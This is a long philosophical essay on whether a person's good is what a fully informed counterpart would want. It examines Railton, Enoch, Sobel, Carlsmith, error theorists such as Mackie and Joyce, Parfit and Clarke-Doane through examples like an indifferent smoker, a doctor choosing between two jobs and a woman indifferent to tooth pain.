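Zhuang concludes only that the account fails in its present form, and allows that a naturalist might find better ways of knowing what A+ would want or another definition of intrinsic interests. Better knowledge alone would not answer the bored David, since he can already be certain what his counterpart wants.

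### People who do not care about the facts either

Lonnie might have a simpler reason not to care what Lonnie-Plus wants. Lonnie-Plus does not exist, and Lonnie may see no reason to obey an imaginary person, however well informed. Railton can reply that Lonnie-Plus gives no orders and that Lonnie can forget about him. A doctor could give Lonnie his whole reason to follow the advice by telling him the facts behind it. This reply should satisfy anyone who objects to taking instructions from an ideal self, provided that the facts bear on something they care about.

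Some people don't care what their informed counterparts want. A 25-year-old smoker, for example, might know what cigarettes will probably do to him by seventy, but care about his next ten years and be indifferent to the rest. His informed counterpart, who has to imagine living that whole life, wants him to stop. The smoker accepts this, and even agrees that he would care about his old age if he could imagine it vividly. But he says that he can't imagine it that way and doesn't care about it.

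The doctor has no further fact to offer him. He hasn't chosen bad means to his ends either, so he has made no mistake on the instrumental conception of reason that Railton adopts. He may have no ideal of prudence that anyone could appeal to. Yet most of us would say that stopping is good for him.

Railton could treat the smoker as he treats Knave. He already holds that moral requirements can apply to a rational person who has no reason to obey them, so he could also say that stopping can be good for the smoker without giving him a reason to stop now. This would save the definition, but some people would then have no more reason to pursue their own good than Knave has to be just. If Railton says the smoker does have a reason to stop, he needs to explain why the concern that vivid imagination would produce should count for more than the indifference the smoker actually feels.

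## Why idealized desires should count for more than actual ones

A 25-year-old smoker might not care about his old age, but he would if he imagined it vividly. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argues that people who think desires make things good can't satisfactorily explain why the concern he would have should count for more than the indifference he has. Enoch meant the argument to apply to theories of reasons and morality too. Sobel's "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009) answers it for theories of a person's good.

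### The watch and the time

Someone who wants to know the time can look at a watch, and can make the watch more reliable by cleaning its mechanism or charging its battery. Enoch points out that these improvements make sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If it were ten past four because the watch showed ten past four, a flat battery would be no defect, since whatever the watch showed would be right.

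Turning A into A+ looks like the same sort of maintenance. If desires were instruments for detecting what is good for a person, better information and reasoning would obviously improve them. But subjectivists think that desires make things good, just as the watch in the imagined case makes the time. They therefore face a dilemma:

1. Either the desires of A+ track what is already good for A, or they make things good for A.
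2. If they track it, there is a clear reason to idealize, but something other than desire makes things good, and subjectivism is false.
3. If they make things good, A+ can't be more *accurate* than A about A's good, so the clear reason to idealize disappears.
4. No other reason to idealize fits the spirit of subjectivism.
5. So subjectivists must either give up their view or idealize arbitrarily.

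Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step. An obvious defence of idealizing is that it gives better results. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has never wanted pineapple but would love the taste. A theory that counted only actual desires would get both cases wrong. Enoch accepts for the sake of argument that idealized desires always give the right answer, but replies that a great many theories could fit the same answers, so a theory needs something more in its favour.

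The philosopher David Lewis suggested that idealizing only extends what people already do. Before a big decision, they try to imagine each option in detail, and they trust the resulting desires more. Enoch agrees that people do this, but thinks they do it because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are discovering values that exist independently of their desires.

Enoch concedes that idealizing is easier to justify for philosophers who say that ordinary thinking about value is partly confused and propose a replacement that keeps what is worth keeping. Sobel counts Railton among them, so the challenge doesn't refute Railton's reforming definition. But Railton still has to argue for the reform, and the smoker may ask why it should favour desires he doesn't have.

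### Wanting a thing as it really is

Sobel thinks Enoch has overlooked the best reason to idealize. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers might ask the taster to rinse between samples, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first flavour. They can do all this without any opinion about which flavour should win, and can even run the test blind. The precautions give the taster an accurate impression of what each flavour is like to eat, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. They don't presuppose a further fact about which flavour is best.

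Full information should lead a person to desire the options in her life as they really are. In one example, a woman wants to marry her sweetheart as she imagines him, but the marriage she would actually get is quite different. Sobel accepts that she desires to marry him, but says that her desire responds to a false picture, whereas informed desires are "more genuinely for their object". He finds a similar idea in the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote of what people would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of how things would turn out.

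This answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well. If people benefit from getting what they want, it matters whether they actually get it, and misinformation can prevent that. Sobel also has a good reply to the suspicion that idealizers have rigged their theory to produce answers they already favoured. Critics often complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, so requiring full information would be an odd way to rig the theory.

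The smoker is also partly misinformed in Sobel's sense. He knows the statistics but has no accurate impression of what it is like to struggle for breath at seventy.

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, Enoch maintains that the problem remains. He again points out that philosophers who tie value to our responses usually count only some of our actual responses. A critic who starts from there can grant that informed desires have a virtue of their own and ask why that virtue gives them authority. Some desires are stronger than others, last longer or have the person's wholehearted approval. A subjectivist who counted only lifelong desires would also have picked out a natural group, but would still have to explain why those desires have authority.

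Sobel can answer that how long a desire lasts doesn't affect whether the person gets what they want, but whether the desire is about the real object does. This answer works better for explaining why some actual desires lack authority than why new ones have it. It explains why the woman's wish to marry shouldn't count, since the marriage wouldn't give her what she wants. But the person who has never wanted pineapple has no mistaken desire to correct, and neither does the smoker, whose problem is that he doesn't care. Sobel also needs to show that the desires these people *would* have can matter for them as they are.

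Enoch also argues that subjectivists should start from actual desires because their view owes its appeal to a thought about actual people. Railton's idea that a person's good must engage them is about that person, not an ideal adviser. Sobel replies that we don't feel alienated from good things just because we haven't yet discovered that we like them. A parent who tells a child "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. It would be strange for a visitor to avoid asking locals about restaurants on the ground that any desire formed in response would be alien. Enoch's starting point would also give authority to every actual desire, including those the person disowns, so it would do little to prevent alienation.

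However, the child already wants to eat something nice, and the visitor already wants a good dinner, so the information may only help them find the means to something they wanted all along. A referee raised this objection about the ice cream test. Sobel answers that Enoch can't use it, because Enoch thinks privileging a person's basic desires needs a justification just as much as idealizing does. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it doesn't help with the smoker.

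Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealization in a subjectivist theory can differ. Sobel's examples make it easy to confuse correcting someone's view of how to get what they care about with changing what they care about. The examples support correction quite strongly. But the smoker would have to acquire a new concern, and Sobel gives him less reason to accept that it has authority.

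### Colour and normal light

In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024), Marko Jurjako defends an account of reasons much like Railton's account of a person's good. On this account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if they are disposed, when rational, to do it on the basis of that fact. Jurjako answers Enoch by comparing reasons with colours. Many philosophers think the science of vision shows that colours depend on perceivers. On such a view, lettuce is green because of how it looks to ordinary perceivers in normal light, but someone who sees it under a red lamp and calls it black is still mistaken. So a property can depend on our responses even though some responses are better guides to it than others. Jurjako's main justification for idealizing is that it allows for this difference between appearance and reality, so that people can be wrong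 about their reasons.

Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, raises two doubts about the comparison between colours and reasons. First, people could give up the idea that colours are intrinsic to objects without losing much, but the idea that reasons have an irreducible authority goes far deeper, so a revision that drops it may abolish reasons altogether. Second, scientists can say fairly easily what normal viewing conditions are, while philosophers still argue about what rationality is.

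Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, replies that his revision gives up only the mind-independent authority that Parfit believed in. Some normativity survives because the revision explains reasons in terms of rationality, which he doesn't try to define in wholly non-normative terms. Railton could say the same about faultless instrumental reasoning, but he would then have to admit a normative element in his definition. Jurjako deliberately leaves the standard of rationality somewhat open, and expects people to refine and negotiate it in the light of their experience. This weakens the comparison with colour. If two communities negotiated different standards, the smoker would still need to know which applied to him.

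A further difficulty is that we judge colours by how things look in normal conditions, not ideal ones. Through a good microscope, blood looks like scattered specks in a clear liquid, but we still think it is red. If a person's good worked the same way, the desires that counted might be those people have in ordinary conditions, with their ordinary ignorance, and the smoker's indifference would count. The need to distinguish appearance from reality doesn't show that idealized desires should count for more either, since we could draw that distinction just as well by counting only the desires people have after a good night's sleep.

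Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, questions the motivation for the whole approach. According to Jurjako, Sun worries that stopping at our concerns under certain conditions is as arbitrary as stopping at brute facts about value. Jurjako answers that his view is simple and makes it unsurprising that we have reasons to pursue what we care about deeply. This may be a good argument for preferring desires to mind-independent values, but it doesn't favour A+'s desires over A's.

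Jurjako has a stronger reply to Enoch's claim that ordinary practice presupposes objective values. He cites surveys in which people's judgments about morality don't clearly show this presupposition. Tanyi objects that believing morality is objective does not amount to holding a realist theory of reasons, and Sun thinks the surveys favour neither side. Jurjako can accept Sun's reading, because Enoch needs the practice to presuppose objective values, not merely to be compatible with them.

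Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, would drop the idealization and use a simpler subjectivism. Jurjako describes how this would work for Sippy, who wants a gin and tonic but has unknowingly received petrol. Sippy shouldn't drink it, because it won't satisfy his actual desire. Asking what he would want after rational deliberation might even give the wrong answer. If he thought hard about dishonest waiters, he might become too frightened to ever want a drink in a bar again.

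Jurjako replies that the counterpart's role is to advise Sippy as he is, so it needn't pass on such fears. He adds that people's motives include ideals and that people revise even their basic desires when they reflect, so he sees no reason to treat some fixed set of desires as decisive. This gives the idealization some basis in the actual person, at least if that person reflects on their desires and is prepared to accept the outcome, which the smoker may not be.

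### Does A+ track something after all?

Enoch argues that the natural reason to idealize is that better conditions make a response more reliable, as a well-kept watch is more reliable about the time. Most subjectivists can't give this reason, because they think the idealized desires are what make things good for a person. Railton seems able to give it. On his view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie, who is dehydrated, because of facts about his body and circumstances (the "reduction basis"), not because Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, would want him to want them. Railton could therefore say that we should consult Lonnie-Plus's wants because they reliably indicate what is good for Lonnie.

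This is partly right. Lonnie's dehydration doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and Lonnie-Plus is better than Lonnie at detecting it. But consider a weather station that reports how cold it "feels" by combining air temperature with wind speed. The temperature and the wind don't depend on the station, so its engineers have good reason to repair a faulty sensor. But the sensors don't measure how much weight to give the wind, so the engineers have to get that from something else, such as how people feel on windy days.

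Railton would get the weights from A's own dispositions, which also belong to the reduction basis. But A has many dispositions, and some of them conflict. The smoker is disposed to care about his old age if he imagines it vividly. He may also be disposed to stop caring again after a year among friends who live for the present. He has both dispositions now. To say which of them bears on his interests, Railton has to ask what A+ would want, which again raises the question of which idealization to use. The tracking answer justifies giving A+ accurate information about A, but it doesn't show why A+'s *reaction* to that information should be the measure of A's good.

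Railton might point out that interests based on full information help explain why Tad recovers and Lonnie doesn't, and might explain why many people who gave up smoking at thirty are glad of it at sixty. But the smoker's present concerns also explain things, such as his misery when somebody hides his cigarettes. Railton therefore needs a further reason to think that one of these explanations, rather than the other, tells us about the smoker's good. His order of explanation answers Enoch's question about information but does little to answer the question about authority.

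### Two informed counterparts for one person

Even if informed desires deserve more weight than actual ones, there may be several ways of becoming informed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is drawn to the view that people should value what their idealized selves would value, explores this problem in *On the limits of idealized values*.

Carlsmith imagines a robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written its only goal, making paperclips, in a particular place in its code. They could make Clippy cleverer and better informed without changing that goal, but they wouldn't need to do this to learn what Clippy values, because they could read the code. Human desires, ideals and habits of thought, however, are tangled together, and the idealization has to produce a coherent set of values from them. Nobody can test an idealization by checking whether it has preserved the person's values, because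 on this view those values are whatever the idealization produces.

Information can change people's values without misleading them. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. It is unclear whether the fully informed version of her should be one who has read it. She would now call the effect brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. The order in which a person learns things may also affect their values, even if they learn everything in the end.

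Take Marta, a doctor choosing between a job at the clinic on the island where she grew up and one researching a rare disease at a laboratory in the capital. She is drawn to both, and she would be about equally healthy and cheerful in either.

Suppose that Marta-Plus imagines life on the island before life in the laboratory. She pictures in full detail forty years of treating families she knows, and she comes to care most about being someone particular people rely on. When she then imagines life in the laboratory, she understands every discovery but finds the life impressive and rather thin. She wants Marta to take the job at the clinic.

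Now suppose Marta-Plus starts with the laboratory. She learns what it is like to work on one question for nine years and finally answer it, and this becomes her standard for a working life. Life on the island then seems friendly but repetitive to her, so she wants Marta to go to the capital.

Both counterparts fully meet Railton's conditions, and each knows that a different order would have produced the other's preference. Railton's definition favours neither of them, and nor does Sobel's rationale, since each wants a life as it really is. The ice cream testers could ask for a rinse between samples to remove the effect of order, but here the first life changes the person who samples the second. Sobel gives the similar example of someone who, after many kisses, can't experience a first kiss as they would have if they had never kissed anyone. He accepts that an idealization loses its rationale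 if it can't guarantee an accurate forecast.

Perhaps a third Marta-Plus could take in both lives at once, but she would still have to decide how much being relied on matters compared with answering a hard question. Carlsmith argues that information can't settle such conflicts. If Marta can't learn what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, she can't learn it from all of them either. We could choose the counterpart who gives the better advice, but the philosopher Arthur Ripstein argued, in a passage that Sobel quotes, that judging idealizations by their results requires an independent standard.

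Only Marta's own attitudes seem to remain. She might trust the counterpart who starts from home. But she may be as torn about whom to trust as she is about the jobs, and if she isn't, it is unclear why her views about procedures should outrank her feelings about the jobs. She could also be wrong to trust that counterpart. To allow for this, we might ask which procedure an ideal Marta would choose, but that is like telling a divided committee to use the best voting procedure to choose a voting procedure. Each counterpart may also approve of the process that produced her. As Carlsmith notes, someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might approve of the brainwashing too.

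The disagreement may be only a limited problem. Carlsmith allows that different idealizations might converge, and that a vague standard can still be useful. Every plausible Marta-Plus might want Marta to turn down a third job that would leave her bored and exhausted. Railton could then say that the clinic and the laboratory are each *a* good for Marta, though neither is *the* good for her, which seems tolerable. If nearly every way of informing the smoker led to the same advice, it would hardly matter which one had special status. The smoker could still ask why any of them should count for more than his present indifference.

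Carlsmith ends by treating idealized selves as possible advisers, and people must choose whether to heed them. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could simply reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to.

This suits Marta, who can listen to both counterparts and then decide for herself, but it is less helpful to Railton, because the smoker may reject his adviser too. If the wants of A+ have authority only over people who grant it, the smoker who refuses is not mistaken about his own good. But Railton looked beyond actual wants because people can be mistaken about their good, as Lonnie was about the milk.

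## The error theorist's charge that nothing has the authority we ascribe to a person's good

Critics such as Rosati and Parfit agree with Railton that some things are good for people, and dispute only his account of what it is to be good for someone. An error theorist about a person's good thinks that nothing is good for anyone, not even clear fluids for Lonnie, because nothing has the authority we ascribe to a person's good.

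### Mackie's argument and its prudential form

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known argument of this kind, about morality, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, divides the argument into a conceptual step, about what moral words mean, and a substantive step, about what exists. Mackie thought that to call something good is to say that it satisfies certain requirements. A good chess move meets requirements that come from the players' aim of winning. But on his view, when people call an act morally good, they mean that it meets requirements that are simply there, like laws that no lawmaker made. Mackie called this "objective prescriptivity" and thought that nothing in the universe has it.

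Later philosophers usually put the point in terms of categorical reasons:

1. Moral judgments imply that people have reasons that depend neither on what they want nor on any convention. For example, someone who ought not to set a cat on fire has a reason not to, whatever they want and whatever the local customs are.
2. Nobody has reasons of this kind.
3. So no judgment that someone morally ought to do something is true.

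Scholars disagree about whether Mackie drew such a sweeping conclusion. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was not a moral nihilist of any kind.

Joyce compares moral talk with the Polynesian notion of *tapu*, a kind of pollution that could spread by touch and be removed by ritual washing. The islanders agreed about which things were tapu, but a European explorer who understood the word would conclude that nothing was, because nothing carries such pollution. The explorer himself might have believed in phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released, and he would have been as wrong about that as the islanders were about tapu.

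People can often drop a false belief about something and go on talking about it as before. Joyce calls a belief "non-negotiable" if giving it up would mean giving up the whole way of talking, and he suggests a test. Suppose foreign chemists have a word that they use much like "phlogiston", but they deny that the substance escapes when things burn. If this denial alone would stop us from translating their word as "phlogiston", the belief that it escapes is non-negotiable.

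Mackie's argument is easy to transpose to a person's good:

1. To judge that X is good for A is partly to judge that A has a reason to seek X, whatever A wants or cares about.
2. Nobody has reasons of this kind.
3. So it is never true that anything is good for anyone.

Railton noticed this possibility in 1989. He does without categorical reasons himself, so he can't easily reject the second premise. He therefore has to deny that calling something good for A ascribes such a reason.

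### A person who does not mind future pain

Kant would also have denied that a person's good has this authority. Foot, in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, reports that Kant classed rules of prudence as hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people only if they have certain desires or interests. But people don't always desire what is in their interest, so a rule that depends on a person's interests may still apply to someone who doesn't care about those interests.

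Suppose that Ines has an infected tooth. Her dentist tells her that without a short, free and painless treatment today, she will be in severe pain for most of next month. Ines believes this but is wholly indifferent to the pain, which wouldn't interfere with anything she cares about. Most people would say that the treatment would be good for her. The first premise depends on whether they would also say that she has a reason to have it.

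If they would, they seem to be ascribing a reason that doesn't depend on anything Ines cares about, and talk of a person's good looks categorical, as the error theorist needs it to be. But the belief that Ines has a reason is also some evidence that such reasons exist. Katz (2008) takes this side against Joyce in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, arguing that reasons grounded in pleasure and pain very likely have some objective standing. The error theorist has to trust our reaction to Ines as a guide to what we mean but not to what reasons she has. This is consistent, since the islanders' beliefs showed what "tapu" meant even though they were wrong about pollution. But it requires an argument against categorical reasons that is more convincing than the thought that a month of severe pain gives someone a reason to see a dentist.

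If people would say that Ines has no reason to have the treatment, then talk of a person's good looks hypothetical, and people aren't ascribing to it the authority that the error theorist denies. They could still call the treatment good for her, much as Railton's Knave can call an act just without having any reason to do it.

The case doesn't decide between these options, because an informed Ines who vividly imagined the month ahead would probably want the tooth treated. People who say that Ines has a reason may be thinking of what she would care about if she saw her situation clearly. To isolate a categorical reason, we have to suppose that even an informed Ines would be indifferent. Parfit used cases like this against theories that base reasons on desires. In Kirchin's collection *Reading Parfit* (2017), Julia Markovits describes his objection that, on such theories, a person with strange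 enough desires might have no reason to avoid future agony. Many readers share Parfit's sense that this can't be right. But nobody has met a person who can imagine agony perfectly and not mind it, so our reactions to such a person are weak evidence of what "good for" ordinarily means.

Joyce's translation test may be more useful here. Some people might use a phrase just as we use "good for", to advise friends, bring up children and plan their own lives, yet say that someone like Ines has no reason to seek what the phrase applies to. We might find this opinion odd, but we would probably still translate the phrase as "good for". If so, categorical authority is at most a negotiable part of the idea of a person's good.

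### How far error theorists extend the charge

Error theorists about morality disagree about whether judgments of a person's good are also false. Jaquet (2023), in *Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory*, traces the disagreement to which feature of moral facts they find objectionable. Some object that these facts would give people categorical reasons, and others that they would be irreducibly normative, meaning not identical to any natural facts.

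Joyce objects to categorical reasons. As Jaquet presents Joyce's argument, a person has a reason to do something, conventions aside, exactly when a fully informed version of that person who deliberated flawlessly would advise it. That advice depends on the actual person's desires, so no such reason is categorical. Jaquet adds that most error theorists of this kind accept that some prudential judgments are true. A smoker should quit if he doesn't want to get cancer, or wouldn't want to if he deliberated flawlessly, but he should keep smoking if he aims to get cancer.

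Joyce, a leading error theorist about morality, relies on an adviser who closely resembles Railton's A+, and he defends this adviser's authority. He thinks it makes sense to ask "so what?" about the advice of an impartial observer, but not about that of an ideally rational version of oneself. But the smoker who is indifferent to his old age seems able to ask it even about his own counterpart's advice. If the smoker is making no mistake, Joyce has the same problem as Railton, and his case for hypothetical reasons of this idealized kind is incomplete.

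Bart Streumer and Jonas Olson object to irreducibly normative facts. Streumer claims that all normative judgments are false, and explicitly includes judgments about what is good for people. According to Jaquet, Olson is very much open to including them. Their objection doesn't affect reasons that consist wholly in natural facts. An error theorist can accept "Lonnie has a reason to drink" if it states only that drinking would settle his stomach, as he wants. The objection applies only if people who say such things mean something more, for instance that Lonnie's wish *supports* drinking in a way that no description of his wishes and his stomach could capture.

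Streumer's claim also covers judgments about what people ought to believe. If these are false too, nobody has a reason to believe an error theory. This doesn't make the theory false, but it is awkward for anyone who argues for it. Fletcher (2017), in *Pain for the Moral Error Theory?*, calls it a vexed question whether someone who held such a view could coherently argue for an error theory.

Other philosophers think Joyce can't limit his error theory to morality. Brendan Cline argues that error theorists reject categorical reasons because nobody has explained their force, yet offer no explanation of how a desire gives anyone a reason. Jaquet replies that Joyce rejects categorical reasons because his argument about which reasons people have excludes them, not because their force is unexplained. Joyce can therefore leave open how desires give people reasons, or even treat it as a brute fact.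 This is a fair defence of Joyce's consistency, but it makes his position depend entirely on his argument that reasons come from desires.

Bedke argues that moral and prudential reasons both involve the same relation, in which a fact counts in favour of an act. Just as someone who doesn't believe in witches shouldn't make an exception for witches who can cast spells only on themselves, someone who finds "counting in favour" mysterious shouldn't accept it just because desires are involved. Jaquet answers that a combination can be odd when none of its parts is. Causation, past events and future events are not odd, but it would be odd if a future event caused a past one. This shows that Joyce's position is coherent. Making it convincing would also require explaining why a fact can't count in favour of an act unless it is connected with the agent's desires.

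### Do moral and prudential judgments stand or fall together?

Fletcher uses the link between morality and a person's good to defend morality:

1. If the arguments for the moral error theory succeed, then parallel arguments show that all judgments about people's good are false.
2. Some judgments about people's good are true.
3. So the arguments for the moral error theory don't succeed.

Philosophers had earlier argued in this way from judgments about what people are justified in believing. Fletcher thinks error theorists can plausibly resist that argument, because such judgments may just be about truth. It sounds incoherent to say that something is likely on my evidence but not reasonable for me to believe. So perhaps a reason to believe something is simply a fact that makes it more likely to be true, which is an unproblematic natural property. Fletcher finds no natural property that would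 account for "good for" in the same way.

He supports this with two imaginary planets, modelled on Moral Twin Earth. On one, people think only theoretical contemplation is good for anybody. They tell friends to have fun only if it helps them contemplate, they seek contemplation for those they love, and they envy anyone who has more time for it. People on the other planet think the same about pleasure. The two peoples seem to disagree about what is good for a person, although their judgments have no natural property in common. Fletcher thinks the same argument works against identifying a person's good with the satisfaction of desires, which would be a problem for Railton. Naturalists can reply as they do to Moral Twin Earth, and Fletcher says such cases are evidence against a reduction but not decisive.

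Jaquet points out that even if Fletcher is right about the planets, it follows only that facts about a person's good are irreducible. Such facts could still give reasons only to people who care about something relevant. So Fletcher's argument challenges Streumer, and Olson if he goes as far as Streumer, but Joyce can accept both Fletcher's claim about the planets and the truth of some prudential judgments.

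Fletcher's description of the planets even gives Joyce some support. We can tell from what the contemplators advise, seek and envy that they are talking about a person's good, without first finding out whether they think someone indifferent to contemplation has a reason to pursue it.

The second premise is harder to resist. To reject it, an error theorist must say that no life has ever gone better than another for the person living it, and that no pain was ever bad for anyone, which is very hard to believe. But almost all the pains that make this hard to believe are pains that people mind. A naturalist can be as certain as Fletcher that such pains are bad for people and still doubt that Ines has a reason to see her dentist.

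### Railton on "rational command"

In a note to *Naturalism and Prescriptivity*, Railton imagines a critic who says that ordinary talk about what is good presupposes "rational command", a requirement of reason that applies to people whatever their ends. The critic claims that philosophers have discovered this presupposition, though ordinary speakers may never have heard of it. Railton's example of a hedonist does without rational command, so the critic accuses the hedonist of scepticism about intrinsic good, or of changing the subject.

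The hedonist isn't convinced that this philosophers' idea of authority is central to what ordinary people say about someone's good. He adds that a doctrine implying that nothing is intrinsically good needs much more support than it has received. It will need still more if a naturalist can explain in another way how a person's good guides action.

Mackie would have disagreed about ordinary people. According to R. M. Hare, Mackie thought that they, and not only some misguided philosophers, take themselves to be uttering objective prescriptions when they use moral language. Whether they also take themselves to be doing so when they talk about a person's good is partly an empirical question that grammar doesn't answer. Joyce lists features that suggest moral sentences state what speakers take to be facts. For example, people put them in the indicative, use them as premises and argue about whether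 they are true. Sentences about what is good for someone share these features, but so do sentences about vitamins, which involve no command of reason.

The hedonist's demand for more support has a weakness, because an islander could have demanded a great deal of support for any doctrine on which nothing is tapu, and he would still have been wrong. So the reply depends heavily on whether the naturalist has a replacement for rational command.

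Railton's account does fairly well here. A defender of Georg Stahl's phlogiston theory could not have saved it by saying that "phlogiston" had always meant what Antoine Lavoisier called oxygen. Phlogiston was supposed to explain burning by escaping from the things that burn, and oxygen does not do that. By contrast, even if nobody is rationally required to pursue their own good, a person's good can still explain why Tad recovers and Lonnie doesn't, and it can still guide people who want their lives to go well. The naturalist gives up only the guarantee that Ines and the smoker have a reason to heed their own good. To show that he has changed the subject, critics would have to show that ordinary speakers regard this guarantee as essential.

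### Parfit's dilemma: non-naturalism or nothing matters

Parfit believed that irreducibly normative truths exist, but he agreed with error theorists like Streumer about what would follow if there were none. In a 2018 review of Singer's volume, Fritz McDonald writes that for Parfit, either non-naturalism is true or nothing truly matters. Sepielli sets out the reasoning for moral claims. If they ascribe irreducibly normative properties, a naturalist has to call them false, which is the error theorist's conclusion. If they don't, Parfit held that they aren't substantive, for the reasons in his triviality objection. Parfit wrote that if naturalism were true, he and others who had spent years asking what matters "would have wasted much of our lives".

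David Copp replies in Kirchin's collection that someone who says water is H2O is explaining what water is, not denying that it exists. Similarly, if mattering is a natural property, which Copp calls "N-mattering", then whatever has it matters. He adds that non-naturalism doesn't guarantee that anything matters either. This seems to answer the charge that naturalism *implies* nihilism. But Copp grants that it may sound glib to say that some natural properties are normative without explaining what makes them so. His own explanation is that norms help people with problems in their ordinary lives, and his main example is the difficulty of living together in a society. Lonnie's choice of drink raises no such difficulty, so Copp would have to find a different problem to explain the authority of a person's good.

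Copp also suggests why Parfit's view is tempting. Someone who loves cats may think of them as lovable in themselves and conclude that no cat is a mere animal, since no mere animal is lovable in itself. Likewise, a person with a settled policy of avoiding wrongdoing thinks of wrong acts as things to be avoided. She may mistake this for a feature of wrongness itself that no natural property could have. People who are used to looking after themselves could make the same mistake about their own good.

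According to Copp, this also helps explain what motivates Mackie's argument. An error theorist might accept the psychology and say that Copp has described the error everyone makes. Copp can answer that the cat-lover's belief that there are cats in the neighbourhood is still true, because her affection colours the belief without being part of what she believes. If the apparent authority of a person's good colours our beliefs in the same way, they can be true even though nothing has that authority. Ines could then share her dentist's belief that the treatment would be good for her, and differ from him only in how the fact strikes her. This explains why a person's good moves most people, but leaves open whether that good gives a reason to someone it doesn't move.

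Mark Schroeder is more cautious. Sepielli reports that in Singer's volume he distinguishes "flamboyant" from "conservative" reductive realism and defends the conservative kind. A conservative thinks that moral facts reduce to natural ones, but would give up the reduction if it turned out to prevent anything from really mattering. Schroeder doesn't expect this to happen. His position makes Parfit's dilemma less alarming, because a conservative who accepted the dilemma would abandon naturalism and go on believing that things matter. But it doesn't show that the dilemma is false, so Schroeder still needs something like Copp's argument. Railton is similarly conservative in holding that a reduction should preserve the central functions of the notion it reduces, though he doesn't count rational command among them.

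Larry Temkin, another contributor, objects that Parfit overlooked the positions in between. Values can be more or less robust, and some that depend on people's minds may still be far from nihilism. Sharon Street, for example, holds that people have reasons, but only because of their own normative attitudes and the ordinary facts. Railton's hypothetical reasons, such as Lonnie's reason to drink clear fluids, also fall in between. Parfit would say they don't make anything matter in the sense he cared about. This disagreement would hardly affect what a doctor can tell Lonnie, but it would affect what the dentist can tell Ines. If Parfit is right, she has a reason to be treated today. On a view like Street's she may have none, although next month she will probably wish she had gone ahead.

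## Whether any fact about value, natural or not, settles what to do

Suppose Ines comes to believe that she has a reason to see the dentist today and that this is a non-natural fact, as Parfit holds. She may still wonder whether to go. If non-natural facts leave that question open too, critics may be asking naturalists for something nobody can supply.

### One woman and two verdicts

Moore asked whether something with a given natural property is good. Clarke-Doane's "new open question" is whether to do what one ought to do. Clarke-Doane argues that any property we call "what we ought to do" has a rival that gives different verdicts, and that a person who knows both verdicts still has to decide which to follow.

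Rosati's orderly woman is considering therapy. If only her own good is at stake, Railton is right about what "good for" refers to, and her informed self would want her to stay as she is, then she ought to stay as she is. We can call something *twin-good* for a person if, after years with other temperaments, they would want it for their actual self. This is the rival standard from the case of the two communities. Changing is twin-good for her, so she *twin-ought* to change. Even if she knows all this and understands all the words, she still has to decide whether to ring the therapist.

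Telling her that she ought to do what is good for her doesn't help, because she also twin-ought to do what is twin-good for her. Telling her which property English speakers call "good for" doesn't help either. Moral Twin Earth was a puzzle about what two communities are talking about, which is not in dispute here. Clarke-Doane remarks that even an omniscient expert on meaning could not resolve such a dilemma.

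Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, also directs the argument at non-naturalists, and applies it to facts about prudence as well as morality. The non-naturalist T. M. Scanlon, for example, accepts any way of talking as true if it is well defined, coherent and consistent with other fields such as science. Talk of a non-natural twin-goodness seems to pass this test as easily as talk of non-natural goodness. If the woman learned that staying had one of these properties and changing had the other, she would be no closer to a decision.

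Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, contrasts such decisions with pure geometry. Euclid's parallel postulate holds in some geometries and fails in others, and mathematicians needn't ask which geometry is right. The woman can likewise accept both verdicts, but she can't both ring the therapist and not ring. Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, adds that a person can fully believe both that she ought to do something and that she twin-ought not to, but can't fully intend both to do it and not to do it. Clarke-Doane concludes that the question of what to do isn't about any fact, and that people answer it by forming an intention.

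### Four replies

Timothy Williamson argues in *Good as Usual* (2025) that normative statements often express truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that people know many of them. Commenting on this work in 2026, Clarke-Doane agrees but doubts that such knowledge settles what to do, and considers four replies Williamson might give.

Williamson could say that people can know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it, so the woman may simply lack motivation. Clarke-Doane answers that the argument concerns deliberation, not motivation. This seems right. The woman could feel strongly drawn to both options and still be undecided, and weak-willed people often feel moved to do things they have decided against.

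Another reply uses "natural" in a sense unrelated to naturalism, in which a property is more natural if it marks a real division in the world. Being an electron, for example, is more natural than being either an electron or a teacup. If goodness is more natural than twin-goodness, perhaps the woman should follow it. Clarke-Doane asks whether naturalness is itself normative. If it isn't, it has no bearing on what to do. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities apply "tasty" to different foods, and one of them likes its foods because they contain a certain chemical element. That community's word may mark a deeper division in nature, but this doesn't give its members better taste. If naturalness is normative, it has a twin of its own, and the woman has to choose again.

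The "tasty" example is convincing, and it is an equally good reason not to use explanatory power to choose between Railton's notion and twin-goodness. The other half of the dilemma is less convincing, because Clarke-Doane assumes that every normative standard has a rival.

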